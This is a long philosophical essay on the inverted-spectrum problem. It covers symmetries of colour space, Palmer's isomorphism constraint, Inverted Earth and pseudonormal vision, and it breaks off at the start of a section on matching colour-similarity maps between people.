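A swap of red and green is harder to rule out, since neither looks like a mixture of other colours, and whether any swap of human colours would go unnoticed depends on the symmetries of colour space. Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block reply that the argument doesn't need human colours. Shoemaker's example is a person who sees only black, white and greys, and Block's is a people much like us whose colour experience lacks the asymmetries that would reveal a swap. If such creatures are possible, relations between experiences don't fix their quality in general. Some philosophers deny that they are possible, arguing that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. But because the reply doesn't rely on ordinary human colour vision, it gives Ana no reason to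 worry about Ben.

In 1884 the German logician Gottlob Frege described a case in which the relations certainly survive. He imagined two beings who can perceive only relations such as whether points lie on a line or lines lie in a plane. Whatever one of them perceives as a point, the other perceives as a plane. In projective geometry, any theorem about space stays true if we exchange the words "point" and "plane". For example, three points that are not on one line lie in exactly one plane, and three planes that do not share a line meet in exactly one point. The two beings would therefore agree about every theorem, so Harrison's objection can't rule out every inversion story. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that there is anything besides the relations for them to differ in.

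Sundström has a different objection, which would apply even to perfectly symmetrical colours. He contrasts ordinary speakers like Ana and Ben with Carl, whose brain surgery has made tomatoes look green to him. Carl learns to say that tomatoes *are* red, but he still says that they *look* green. Ana and Ben are supposed to agree even about how things look. They speak the same language, so they mean the same thing when they say that the tomato looks red, and both believe it. But if their experiences are inverted, Sundström argues, the tomato doesn't look the same colour to both of them, so at least one of them is always wrong about how things look to them.

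The best reply is that a tomato can look red to both of them even though looking red feels different to each. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, separates a "colour-feeling" aspect of experience from a "colour-representing" aspect, which presents colour as a property of objects. Block draws a similar line and holds that a phrase like "looks red" expresses only what the experience represents. This answers Sundström, but it assumes that our shared words for how colours look leave out the felt quality. Defenders of inversion therefore need much of the communication thesis to describe the case, so they can't use the case as independent evidence for the thesis.

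### One person, before and after

Shoemaker tried to make inversion between people intelligible by starting with inversion in one person. He took the case from Wittgenstein, who imagined someone saying that today he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red, and that the glowing coals look cold, and we would understand him. Suppose red and green change places for Ana overnight. She remembers how tomatoes used to look, and she can tell Ben that they now look the way lettuces did. This fits the communication thesis, because what she tells him is a relation between two of her own experiences.

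Ana then gets used to the change and calls tomatoes "red" without thinking, though she still remembers the old look. Later she forgets the old look, and from then on she behaves as if she had only had amnesia. If she can live like that for years, it seems that someone else could live like that from birth, which is the case Locke described.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who rejects qualia, doubts the middle of the story. If Ana again uses colour words spontaneously and nothing seems odd to her, perhaps her colours have changed back, and she may be misremembering when she claims that things used to look different. She couldn't tell whether this had happened. But a defender of the story can ask what would have changed the colours back, since people don't normally find that tomatoes look different after they lose some memories.

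The last stage faces an objection that Shoemaker named the "Frege–Schlick view", on which we can compare experiences within one person but not between people. One argument against this view supposes that the way colours look to Ana changes between Monday and Tuesday, while nothing changes for Ben. If tomatoes looked the same to both of them on Monday, they can't look the same to both on Tuesday, so Ana and Ben differ on at least one of the days. A defender of the view will answer that there was never any fact about whether they matched on Monday. Many economists say something similar about preferences. Ana can like tea more than she did last year, but it may make no sense to ask whether she likes it more than Ben does. The view is consistent, and one can hold it without the Vienna Circle's criterion of meaning. But it is hard to believe when two people are exact physical duplicates, because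 then it seems obvious that tomatoes look the same to both.

### From conceivable to possible

Some things we can conceive of are impossible. Nobody can discover just by thinking that gold atoms have 79 protons, so a story about gold with 80 protons may contain no contradiction that we could find by thought alone. But gold could not have had 80 protons, because a substance whose atoms have 80 protons is mercury. Inversion might likewise be conceivable but impossible, in which case the second premise fails.

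Functionalists have a reason to reject the inverted spectrum. They hold that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it is connected with other states. If chess players replace lost bishops with spare knights, those knights are bishops for that game. Likewise, if tomatoes cause a state in someone that resembles the one they get from strawberries and makes them say "red", a functionalist will say that this state is the experience of red. A defender of inversion can reply that the spare knight still has a horse's head, and that the look of red is like the horse's head. Functionalists deny that experience has any such feature. Browning and Adams, in *Philosophy and Science in the Modern Age*, report that many critics of qualia hold a similar view. According to these critics, a person who sees a cherry and a leaf learns to tell the colours apart and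 how they relate, but there is no further fact about the redness of red.

Shoemaker was a functionalist, but he thought that functional role settles only how alike two experiences are, not which quality each has.

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who first used inversion against functionalism in 1972, relied mainly on the claim that inversion is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if coherence is enough, we can refute functionalism more simply by imagining a zombie, a being that functions just as we do but has no experiences. That seems right about functionalism, but zombies don't help against the individuation thesis. A zombie has no experiences, so it can't be a case of experiences with the same relations but different qualities.

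The communication thesis doesn't depend on the second premise. Even if inversion is impossible, so that the full pattern of relations determines what Ana's experience of red is like, someone born blind could not work out what red looks like from the pattern. The philosopher Joseph Levine makes a related point about physical explanations. He thinks that everything is physical and that inversion is impossible, but he argues that our ability to imagine it shows a gap in what physical theories explain.

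### Pseudonormal vision

Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996) that theories of colour blindness predict actual cases of inversion. To tell red from green, the brain compares signals from two kinds of cell in the retina, L cones and M cones, which normally contain different pigments. On one genetic theory, some colour-blind people have the M pigment in both kinds of cone and others have the L pigment in both, so comparing the signals doesn't help them tell red from green. A few people should inherit both changes, which would swap the two pigments. They could still tell red from green, because their two kinds of cone would respond differently. But a tomato would affect their M cones in the way that it affects Ana's L cones. If the rest of their visual system has the usual wiring, it will respond to tomatoes as hers responds to lettuces. The vision scientist Thomas Piantanida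 estimated in 1974 that about 14 men in 10,000 inherit both changes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it now seems unlikely that there are people whose L and M cones have swapped pigments. One reason is that the two types of cone seem to differ in little except their pigment. If so, an L cone with the M pigment is simply an M cone, and it has no L-specific wiring that would carry the wrong signal.

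Nida-Rümelin's argument doesn't require that such people exist. She proposed that no philosophical theory should treat a hypothesis as incoherent, unstatable or false if colour scientists accept or seriously consider it. This rule is reasonable for incoherence but too strong for falsehood, since scientists often seriously consider two hypotheses that can't both be true.

Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, stresses that Nida-Rümelin's case depends on vision scientists' describing the condition as an inversion of experience. Ross accepts that someone could have exchanged pigments, but that is a fact about the eye. To infer exchanged experiences from it, we have to assume that the look of red belongs to a certain nerve pathway, regardless of what normally activates that pathway. A functionalist would say that if tomatoes have excited the other pathway since birth, activity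 in that pathway is the experience of red. A genetic test could not settle whether the assumption or the functionalist is right.

If the assumption about pathways is true, Locke was wrong to say that nobody could know. A test of Ben's genes might give Ana good reason to think that tomatoes look to him the way lettuces look to her, although he could never have told her so. The knowledge thesis would then be false, but the communication thesis could still be true.

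### Inverted Earth

The third premise assumes that no relation is missing from the list. One that might be missing is the relation between an experience and the colour it represents in the world. *Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) describes a case meant to show that quality doesn't depend on this relation either. On Inverted Earth everything has the opposite colour from its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are inverted too, so they call their sky "blue". Scientists knock Ana out, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and take her there. The lenses cancel the change in her surroundings, so when she wakes up the sky looks as it always has, and she and her neighbours both call it "blue".

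At first she mistakenly believes that the sky is the same colour as the sky at home. Block argues that after many years among these people her words come to mean what theirs do. Her "blue" then means yellow, and her experience correctly represents the sky as yellow. But what it is like for her to look at the sky has stayed the same, even though the colour that her experience represents has changed.

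Philosophers dispute both that the colours Ana's experiences represent would change and that the quality of those experiences would stay the same. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* (Bain 2007) sorts theories by whether they accept the first claim. Someone can accept it and still deny the second. *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* (Bartlett) discusses views on which moving to a place with a different sky must sooner or later change what it is like to look up. On such a view the sky gradually comes to look yellow to Ana without her ever noticing, which is hard to believe. The thought experiment also has practical difficulties. For example, green things tend to look darker in reddish light, so at sunset the peppers of Inverted Earth would look darker to her than peppers did at home.

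Even if Block is right, the case doesn't threaten the individuation thesis. Ana's experiences keep both their relations to one another and their qualities throughout, as they should if those relations fix the qualities. Block's case does count against the suggestion that relations to outside colours are what the list was missing.

### Naming the quality

According to the fourth premise, inverted people could never communicate the difference. Some philosophers have inferred something stronger, that nobody can even name the quality in a shared language. Suppose inversion is common in some community, and its members introduce the word "rho" for the quality that experiences of red things have. Their experiences of red things don't all share one quality, so "rho" doesn't name one. Suppose also that inversion never happens among us, and we introduce "rho" in the same way and use it exactly as they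 do. If use settles what a word names, our "rho" doesn't name a quality either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the last step. Both communities assume, when they introduce the word, that red things give everyone the same quality. That is true only of our community, so the word can name a quality for us but not for them. Similarly, suppose the people of two villages each call the spring that feeds their wells "Old Meg". If one village has a single spring and the other has several, the name picks out a spring only in the first, even if the villagers talk exactly alike. So inversion doesn't make qualities ineffable in the sense that nobody can name them, but people couldn't tell from what they say to one another about colours which kind of community they live in.

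## Symmetries of a quality space

Ana and Ben could have swapped colours without ever finding out only if the swap is a symmetry of colour space. We can therefore find every swap that could stay hidden by listing the symmetries.

### As many matchings as symmetries

Suppose that Ana's colour experiences and Ben's have the same structure, so at least one isomorphism, *f*, matches hers with his. Each symmetry of Ana's colours gives a different isomorphism when we apply the symmetry first and then *f*. We get every isomorphism this way. If *g* is one of them, then going from Ana's colours to Ben's by *g* and back by *f* in reverse preserves all the relations among Ana's colours, so it is a symmetry, and following it with *f* gives *g*. So there are exactly as many isomorphisms as symmetries.

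Ana's first table of four colours has eight symmetries, counting the trivial one, which moves nothing. If Ben fills in the same numbers, there are eight ways to match his experiences with hers, and all eight fit the numbers equally well. Her uneven table has only the trivial symmetry, so there is only one way to match their experiences.

To get from here to the inverted spectrum, we need two assumptions. One is that Ana and Ben have the same set of colour qualities, though perhaps from different objects. The other is that the relations belong to the qualities, so that red is more like orange than like green in anyone who experiences all three. (Schlick called such relations internal.) We can then pair the quality Ana gets from each object with the quality Ben gets from it. If Ana and Ben agree about every relation, this pairing is a symmetry of the set of qualities. If the only symmetry is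 the trivial one, which maps each quality to itself, then each object gives them both the same quality.

### Palmer's count

The psychologist Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, applied this reasoning to human colour vision. He started with a literal reading of Locke, on which Ben sees the rainbow upside down. On Newton's colour circle, this is a reflection about the diameter through 550 nanometres, roughly the middle of the visible range. Where Ana sees red, Ben sees purple, and where she sees yellow, he sees cyan. He still says that red is more like orange than like green, because he sees these as purple, blue and yellow-green, and purple is more like blue than like yellow-green. Any other reflection about a diameter, and any rotation, would also preserve such judgements. If similarity on the circle were the only relation, infinitely many swaps would therefore be undetectable.

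People also agree that orange and many other colours look like mixtures, while one shade each of red, yellow, green and blue contains no trace of another colour. These four are the unique hues. With his rainbow upside down, Ben would find pure colours at what everyone calls purple, orange, cyan and yellow-green, and he would say that red looks like a mixture. A swap can stay hidden only if it sends unique hues to unique hues. Four reflections and four rotations do this, but one of the rotations is a full turn, which changes nothing. That leaves seven non-trivial symmetries, the same seven as in Ana's first table.

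Colours also differ in lightness, which turns the circle into a solid with white at the top and black at the bottom. Vivid yellows are much lighter than vivid blues. If the yellow and blue experiences changed places, Ben would say that blue is lighter than yellow, unless black and white had changed places too. A quarter turn fails either way, because it puts yellow where red or green was, and these are neither the lightest nor the darkest of the four. Palmer concluded that three non-trivial symmetries remain:

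- red and green change places
- blue and yellow change places, and so do black and white
- all three pairs change places

He considered the red–green swap by far the most plausible. Another reason to set the other two aside is that they reverse which of two colours is lighter. If white things look black to Ben, what he calls "lighter" is what Ana would call "darker". These swaps count as symmetries only if we consider how far apart two colours are in lightness and ignore which is lighter. If Ana and Ben mean the same by "lighter", only the red–green swap is left.

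### Orange, pink and brown

Colour words may rule out even that one. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay found that languages draw their basic colour terms from a small common stock. English has eleven: the four unique hues, black, white, grey, orange, purple, brown and pink. Kay and Chad McDaniel later analysed orange as the overlap of red and yellow, purple as red and blue, pink as white and red, and brown as black and yellow. Their analysis lets us work out where each of Palmer's three swaps would send these colours.

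| | Red–green | Blue–yellow and black–white | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | yellow-green | purple | blue-green |
| purple | blue-green | orange | yellow-green |
| pink | light green | dark red | dark green |
| brown | brown | light blue | light blue |

English has no basic term for yellow-green, blue-green, light green, dark red, dark green or light blue (Russian has one for light blue). Pink therefore counts against all three swaps. If basic terms mark natural divisions in colour experience, Ben, with red and green swapped, should find it odd that English has a basic term for pink, which looks pale green to him, but none for the colour he sees as pink.

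Palmer doubted that this would show in Ben's behaviour. A lifetime of using "orange" and "pink" might have shaped his thinking so much that the terms seem natural to him. The terms may also exist for reasons unrelated to how colours look. *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* (Oxford University Press) suggests examining how people respond to pink, which has special properties that light green lacks, and cites an experiment by Delwin Lindsey, Angela Brown and colleagues on searching for pale colours. But the title of their paper attributes the results to colour channels, "not color appearance or color categories". If that is right, pink's advantage in their task is not evidence about how pink looks.

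### Exact and approximate symmetry

Palmer calls the three remaining symmetries approximate, meaning that they change some relations slightly instead of preserving them all. For example, exchanging red and green in Ana's uneven table, where she rates red–yellow 5 and yellow–green 3, changes those two ratings by 2 points each and leaves the other four alone.

Suppose that Ana's and Ben's ratings of any pair each vary by about 2 points from one occasion to the next. If she rates red–yellow 5 once and he rates it 3, they can conclude very little. But if each of them rates the pair a hundred times, their averages will vary by only about 0.2, and a difference of 2 will be clear. With enough trials, they could detect a swap that is very nearly a symmetry, but no number of trials would reveal a swap that is an exact symmetry.

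This assumes that Ben would have averaged 5 if his colours were not swapped. People with normal colour vision differ somewhat, for example over which light looks pure green, so his 3 might just be an individual difference. He and Ana can look at other pairs, because a red–green swap predicts a particular set of changes that individual differences probably won't reproduce. But if the asymmetry of colour space around red and green is smaller than the ordinary differences between people, more testing won't help. Researchers study how the two compare by aligning similarity judgements from different people.

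### Why more relations leave fewer symmetries

Adding a relation to a structure never creates a symmetry, because any symmetry of the richer structure must still preserve all the old relations. The added relation usually destroys some symmetries. Carnap relied on this when he proposed adding roads and telephone lines to his railway map until no two stations were alike. Adding new items, however, can create symmetries. Swapping blue and yellow is a symmetry of Palmer's three-dimensional space only because black and white can be swapped at the same time.

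The anthropologist Robert MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, argued that swapping red with green, or yellow with blue, would change which chips people choose as the best examples, because red, yellow, green, blue, black and white are each purest at a different level of lightness. Suppose the purest red is darker than the purest green. If Ben's experiences of the two are swapped, he gets his purest red experience from a green chip that is darker than the one Ana would choose, so he will choose a darker chip as the best "green". The swap could avoid this only by shifting lightness as well, and then he would disagree with her about which chips are lighter. This test doesn't depend on which colours have names.

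The philosopher C. L. Hardin has long argued that colour space is too lopsided to invert, a question he returned to in *Reinverting the spectrum* (1997). For example, yellow stops looking yellow when heavily darkened, but blue still looks blue. This asymmetry counts against an inversion that swaps blue with yellow and black with white. When Ana mixes black into yellow paint, it turns brown, and she says it isn't yellow any more. Ben sees a blue that is getting paler. A pale blue still looks blue, so he should say the brown paint still looks "yellow". For the two of them to agree, the blue he sees would have to stop being blue as it got paler, and it is doubtful that such a colour would be blue.

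Hardin wanted to defend the view that experiences are brain processes. His opponents say that the process that goes with seeing green could just as easily have gone with seeing red, since we can imagine it. Hardin (1998), in *Philosophy and Color*, answered that the same argument would also count against identifying heat in a simple gas with the motion of its molecules, since we can imagine that heat had turned out to be a subtle fluid, as the physicist Sadi Carnot once supposed. The asymmetries also make the swap between red and green harder to imagine, because anyone who tries to picture red in place of green has to move the neighbouring colours too, and they don't fit.

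Red also looks warm and green looks cool, which might rule out the red–green swap, but only if the warmth goes with the quality and not with whatever causes it. If warmth is part of how red looks, and Ben has the two colours swapped, he will say that leaves look warm. If people call red warm only because embers are red, Ben will have learned to call embers warm like everyone else, though they look green to him, and he and Ana will never disagree. The same problem arises with emotions and links to other senses. Hardin notes that colours can delight, excite and depress us, but if blood excites Ana because of what it means, it will excite Ben too, whatever it looks like to him.

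In a doctoral dissertation, Manalansan (2025) found that people's ratings of colours as warm or cool line up with an asymmetry in perceptually uniform colour spaces, which are scaled so that colours the same distance apart look equally different. This suggests that warmth is more than a learned association with fire. But if the distances between colours are already asymmetric, warmth may not rule out any symmetry that the distances allow.

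### Different qualities in the same pattern

Like Ana's uneven table, a human colour space with no symmetry would rule out only rearrangements of the same qualities. Palmer points out that Ben's experiences might come from a different set of qualities. His colour space could be a slightly shrunken copy of Ana's, so that the most vivid red he ever sees is one she would find rather dull. Counting just noticeable differences wouldn't reveal this if he were also more sensitive to small differences in his experience. Or his colours could be nothing like hers. Asymmetry rules out neither possibility, because we can shrink a lopsided shape, or build it out of different materials, as easily as a symmetrical one.

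So Ana's inference about the tomato depends on assuming that she and Ben have the same qualities to begin with. Palmer thinks this is hard to justify at present, given how much people's visual nervous systems differ. Someone who thinks that similar brains produce similar experiences would naturally assume it, but then the inference depends largely on the similarity of brains.

Cohen (1999), in *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism*, made two objections to using Palmer's results to defend functionalism. One was that many non-trivial transformations survive Palmer's constraints. The other was that the constraints come from how human visual systems happen to be built, whereas functionalism is meant to apply to every possible mind, including creatures like the ones Shoemaker and Block imagined, for whom the asymmetry of our colour space is irrelevant. This seems right. Hardin's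 asymmetries may give Ana good reason to doubt that Ben's colours are swapped, but they don't show that role determines quality in general.

### Kleiner's non-collatable aspects

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, turned the principle about symmetries into a general framework. He calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method can establish its identity across an experiment's subjects. His examples are colour experiences and awe. People can name several kinds of awe they have felt, but no procedure shows whether one person's is the same as another's. He argues that anything ineffable is non-collatable, whether it is ineffable in principle or only because of how our minds are built. He defines "qualia" as all the non-collatable aspects of experience.

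He assumes that relations between qualia, such as similarity and intensity, *are* collatable. A referee questioned this, and he replied that the framework has to ignore any relation that isn't.

Each subject labels her own qualia. She may choose any labels she likes, as long as different qualia get different labels and the labels fit the shared relations. The set of labels with these relations is the "experience space" *E*. If she changes her labels in a way that still fits the relations, the change is a symmetry of *E*. So other people can't tell a label *e* apart from any label that a symmetry puts in its place, and Kleiner collects these into a set, [*e*]:

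*[e] = {e′ : e′ = s(e) for some symmetry s of E}*

He argues that only such sets have a meaning that different people can share. On Ana's first table, "red" could be any of the four colours, so [red] has four members. If she reports seeing red and then green, Ben learns a bit more. A symmetry can turn this pair only into a pair of colours rated 1, in either order, so there are four possibilities, compared with eight for red followed by yellow. On her uneven table, every set has one member, so each label is unambiguous. If the red–green swap is the only non-trivial symmetry, "yellow" is unambiguous, but "red" could mean red or green.

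Kleiner lists three kinds of collatable relation for actual colours: whether a change of colour looks continuous, what a mixture of two colours looks like, and which of two pairs differs more. Together they make *E* a three-dimensional space with a measure of distance. Its symmetries are the transformations that preserve distance. He leaves open which transformations these are, because that depends on measurement, but he notes that some sequences of colours might be unambiguous. Scientists could then study those experiences in the usual way, even though they have no direct way to compare them.

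This is too optimistic if it means that they would know what the experiences are like. Ben can tell from an unambiguous label which place in the structure Ana is talking about. He can tell which quality fills that place only if he and Ana have the same qualities, and Kleiner simply assumes in his colour example that a large class of people have the same set of possible colour experiences.

When [red] does have several members, Kleiner thinks there is still a fact about which one a subject experiences, and that a theory linking experience to the brain could address it. The theory must not depend on anyone's choice of labels, just as general relativity doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. But its symmetries may change brain states along with labels. Suppose a theory pairs red with brain state *p* and green with brain state *q*. If we exchange only the labels, we get a different theory,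 but if we exchange the brain states too, we get the original pairs back. The theory can therefore imply that people in *p* and people in *q* have different experiences, although nobody can say which of the two is "really" red. If tomatoes put Ana in *p* and Ben in *q*, the theory would imply that tomatoes look different to them. Nida-Rümelin argued similarly from exchanged pigments to exchanged colours. Both conclusions are only as strong as the evidence that a given brain state goes with the same quality in everyone.

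## The isomorphism constraint on behavioural evidence

Besides swaps of human colours, Palmer considered colour experiences with qualities quite unlike ours, or with no qualities at all. He argued that behaviour can reveal the structure of anyone's colour experience but not any difference that leaves that structure unchanged. He called this the isomorphism constraint.

### Deriving the constraint

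Suppose Ana and Ben take the same tests with the same paint chips. Let *a(x)* be the experience Ana has when she looks at chip *x*, and *b(x)* the experience Ben has. If someone asks Ana whether chip *y* or chip *z* looks more like *x*, her answer depends on whether *a(y)* or *a(z)* is more like *a(x)*. Suppose also that an isomorphism *f* takes each of her experiences to the one Ben gets from the same chip, so that *b(x) = f(a(x))* for every chip. Since *f* preserves likeness, *b(y)* is more like *b(x)* than *b(z)* is exactly when *a(y)* is more like *a(x)* than *a(z)* is. So Ben gives the same answer as Ana. The argument also works for matching chips, rating how different they are and saying whether a colour looks like a mixture.

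Naming a colour involves only one chip, but it also depends on the relation between a present experience and remembered ones. Ana learned "red" from samples, and she now applies it to whatever looks enough like them. If Ben learned the word from the same samples, he will use it for the same chips.

The derivation assumes that experiences affect behaviour only through their relations. Someone might object that the look of blood alarms people because of its quality, so Ben, who experiences a different quality when he sees blood, would stay calm. A defender of Palmer can reply that the link between that look and alarm is one more relation that *f* must preserve. This protects the constraint but makes it less informative, because anything about a quality that affects behaviour then counts as structure.

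We can still learn a lot from behaviour. A person with normal colour vision generally needs three adjustable lights to match the colour of any other light, while someone with severe red–green colour blindness needs only two. The colour-blind person's colour experiences therefore vary along fewer dimensions, and no isomorphism matches them with Ana's. But these tests don't show which colours he sees.

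### The colour machine and the colour room

The derivation requires only that Ana's states *a(x)* are related in a certain way and that those relations produce her answers, so the states need not be experiences. Palmer used this to extend the constraint from altered experience to missing experience. He imagined a colour machine that processes light as people do and gives the same judgements about colours. Its internal states have the same structure as Ana's experiences, yet few people would say that it sees anything. By the same reasoning, Ben could be a colour zombie, someone who has no colour experience but calls tomatoes red and says they look a bit like oranges.

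The isomorphism constraint would be trivial without the condition that the relations produce the answers. By Newman's argument, for any four colours there is some relation under which a spoon, the Moon, a bus ticket and Napoleon have the same structure, but nothing answers questions about colour because of that relation.

Palmer's colour room adapts an argument by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding Chinese. In Palmer's version, the person in the room works out the right colour words by following rules, without experiencing the colours he names. Palmer concluded that something could function as our colour vision does without having colour experience, which would refute functionalism.

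The philosopher Alex Byrne replied that the colour room argument is invalid. One gap is that the clerk in the room is only part of the system that names the colours, and a whole can have features that its parts lack. No single cell in Ana's brain sees red either. It may be hard to believe that a room full of paperwork sees colours, but the clerk's failure to see them isn't a reason to deny it.

Viger (1999) objected that the colour machine is far too simple to match human colour experience. He argued that brains actively produce experiences through processes that scientists can investigate, and that there is no passive observer inside to notice a difference that the processes don't make. Robert Van Gulick, in *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), likewise held that neither example shows that experience could be missing. He added that the nature of colour experience depends on relations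 outside colour space as well as inside it. Ana's red is connected with what she remembers, what catches her eye and what she wants to eat. A machine that only names and compares chips has none of these connections, so even if it sees nothing, that doesn't show that something with all of them could see nothing.

This is a good reply to the examples, but it does not refute the constraint. If we add Ana's memories and appetites to the structure, fewer beings will share it, and the derivation will still apply to those that do. Van Gulick agreed that the limit is plausible and said that it poses no difficulty for functionalists, who argue for such limits themselves. Palmer thought of the constraint as a limit on what behaviour can tell us about experience. Functionalists identify an experience with its role, so they can accept every step of the derivation and deny that there is anything more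 for behaviour to reveal.

Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on functionalism, about which he was even more pessimistic than Palmer. He argued that it is logically impossible for two sets of experiences to differ in quality but share all their relations, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. If he is right, behaviour that reveals the structure of experience also reveals its quality. But if the communication thesis is true and words convey only relations, nobody could specify the difference in quality even if such a case were possible. Harrison would therefore need to show that the description contradicts itself, not just that nobody can complete it.

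### Changes within one person

Brain damage occasionally produces something a little like a colour zombie. A patient known as HJA, who had worked in fine art and advised on colour, reported after his injury that he saw only shades of grey. His brain still responded to colour differences between patches of equal brightness, and he could match such patches better than chance. He was poor at judging whether his matches were right, even when they were. Unlike a zombie, he reported that he had lost colour, which he could do because he had once seen it.

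Palmer thought the best hope for a science of experience lies in making comparisons of this kind deliberately. Experimenters would change something in a person's biology and ask her whether her experience had changed. Suppose a drug alters one chemical in Ana's visual system. She rates every pair of chips as before, but she says that tomatoes look different. Comparing her ratings with Ben's could not have revealed this. The experimenters would have learned that the chemical affects the quality of her colours and not just their arrangement. They could then test other parts of the visual system in the same way to find out which ones matter.

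This doesn't break the constraint. As in Shoemaker's story of the overnight swap, Ana is reporting one more relation, which the experimenters hadn't tested. They learn that the look has changed, but not what it was before or what it is now.

A few people are colour-blind in only one eye, so they can compare colour-blind with normal vision without relying on memory. In the 1950s the psychologists Clarence Graham and Yun Hsia asked one such woman to match lights shown to her colour-blind eye with lights shown to the other. She matched nearly all of them to a single blue or a single yellow. This suggests that people who are colour-blind in the same way in both eyes see the world in blues and yellows. But her matches support this only if her brain, which developed with one normal eye, treats signals from the colour-blind eye as theirs do.

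Comparisons over time depend on memory. If the drug altered Ana's memory of colours along with her vision, she would say nothing had changed. Some people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist they can still see, so a person can be wrong about even a very large change. A report that everything looks the same is therefore weaker evidence than a report of a difference.

### Why comparing two people is harder

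Suppose that experimenters have done all this with both Ana and Ben, and know that brain states *p* and *q* give each of them two different qualities. We can write *A(p)* for the quality that *p* gives Ana and *B(p)* for the quality that it gives Ben. The results fit the hypothesis that *A(p) = B(p)* and *A(q) = B(q)*. They fit equally well if *A(p) = B(q)* and *A(q) = B(p)*, provided that exchanging the two qualities preserves the relations the experimenters have tested. More experiments on Ana alone and Ben alone won't distinguish these hypotheses, because none of them compares Ana's qualities with Ben's. Palmer concluded that objective knowledge of another person's experience appears to be impossible.

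Connecting the two brains with a cable would not solve the problem. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett imagined a device that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. The second person reports a yellow sky and red grass. A technician then turns the plug round, and the second person reports a blue sky and green grass. Dennett asked which way round is right. To find out, the engineers would have to adjust the device until the two people's reports agreed, so they would still be relying on the reports they had hoped to get beyond.

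### Is experience a special case?

Lockhead and Huettel (1999), in *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, argued that the barrier Palmer describes extends to all knowledge, and that it becomes less distinct as theories get stronger. Any body of evidence fits more than one theory. If someone suggested that everything, including rulers and people, doubled in size last night and that the laws of nature changed to compensate, no measurement could refute it. But physicists don't conclude that science can't study size. They prefer the simpler theory, and many people would say the supposed doubling isn't a real difference.

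Palmer's constraint has the same logic. If we know a set of items only through certain relations, we know it only up to an isomorphism that preserves those relations. This holds for stations on a map and for Russell's physical events as much as for colours, so to this extent the constraint isn't a discovery about experience.

Experience is different because somebody seems to have the missing information. Nobody could notice the overnight doubling, but Ana apparently knows very well how tomatoes look to her. Her ratings leave this open, but the two theories aren't equally good for everybody. One of them seems to be false, and Ana seems to have the evidence but can't pass it on.

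Byrne thought that Palmer's barrier rests on a popular but highly suspect conception of visual experience. This complaint is often aimed at the idea that Ana inspects an inner picture that Ben can't see. If her experience consists just in the tomato's looking red to her, she can tell Ben what it is like by saying that the tomato looks red. This removes the inner picture but leaves open whether the tomato's looking red is the same for both of them. Block's view, on which "looks red" expresses only what an experience represents, also leaves that question open without an inner picture.

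Lockhead and Huettel also offered evidence that people with similar bodies have isomorphic experiences. When black and white bars flicker in certain patterns, people see colours that aren't in the light. Lockhead and Huettel found that the perceived relations between these colours were as similar from person to person as those between pigment colours. This makes it less likely that people agree about colours merely because they handle the same paints and fruit. But it is evidence only that experiences are isomorphic, and Palmer never said that such evidence was impossible to get.

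### Similar brains and common descent

We can put the constraint in terms of probability. Let *S* be the hypothesis that tomatoes look the same to Ana and Ben, and *D* the hypothesis that they look different although the structure of the two people's experiences is the same. Let *E* be everything the two of them do and say. Bayes' theorem gives

*P(S | E) / P(D | E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | D)]*

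By the constraint, *E* is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the last fraction is 1. Our odds on *S* against *D* should therefore be the same after watching Ana and Ben as before, however often they agree. Any justification for thinking that tomatoes look the same to them must come from something other than their agreement.

The obvious place to look is their biology. In both of them, tomatoes excite similar cells in similar eyes and then similar parts of the visual cortex. If *D* is still true, something must make the qualities differ. It could be an undiscovered difference in their brains, or the laws connecting brains with experience could work differently for Ana and Ben. The second option is very strange, because no other law of nature that we know of differs between individuals. If we use simplicity to reject the overnight doubling, we can use it here too. So anyone who denies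 that we can have good reason to believe anything about the quality of another person's experience is holding experience to a stricter standard than the rest of science.

An undiscovered difference in their brains is a more serious possibility, but common descent makes it less likely. Ana and Ben have similar colour vision because they inherited it from shared ancestors. Tens of millions of years ago, an ancestor of humans, apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia acquired a second copy of a pigment gene, and the two copies became the genes for the L and M pigments. Things that come from one source tend to be alike even in details that nobody has checked, as two copies of an old book tend to share misprints. Honeybees also compare signals from three kinds of receptor, but their colour vision evolved separately from ours, so we have much less reason to expect hidden similarities. Common descent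 is therefore a reason to think that Ben isn't a colour zombie, but it gives no evidence either way about the colour machine, which shares no ancestry with us.

Natural selection does not strengthen the argument, because it acts only on differences that affect survival or reproduction. If two brain arrangements produced the same behaviour but different qualities, selection could not favour either, and both might persist in the population, as different blood groups do. How likely this is depends on how many ways there are to build the same colour vision, and people's eyes vary more than their behaviour suggests. Some people with normal colour vision have about as many L cones as M cones, while others have around sixteen times as many. They nevertheless choose nearly the same light as pure yellow, probably because the visual system adjusts to the light it receives. A defender of *S* can say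 that this adjustment makes their experiences alike, but agreement about pure yellow is behaviour, which *D* also predicts.

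## Measured colour similarity compared between people

Whether Ben could hide a swap of red and green depends on how lopsided colour space is compared with the ordinary differences between people. A group in Japan and Australia that includes the neuroscientists Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Masafumi Oizumi has developed a relevant method. They collect ratings of how alike colours look, build maps from the ratings, and try to fit one map onto another without using the colours' names. They call such a map a "qualia structure". By "qualia" they mean only what experiences are like, and they leave open whether anything about experience is intrinsic or incommunicable.

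### Matching two maps without labels

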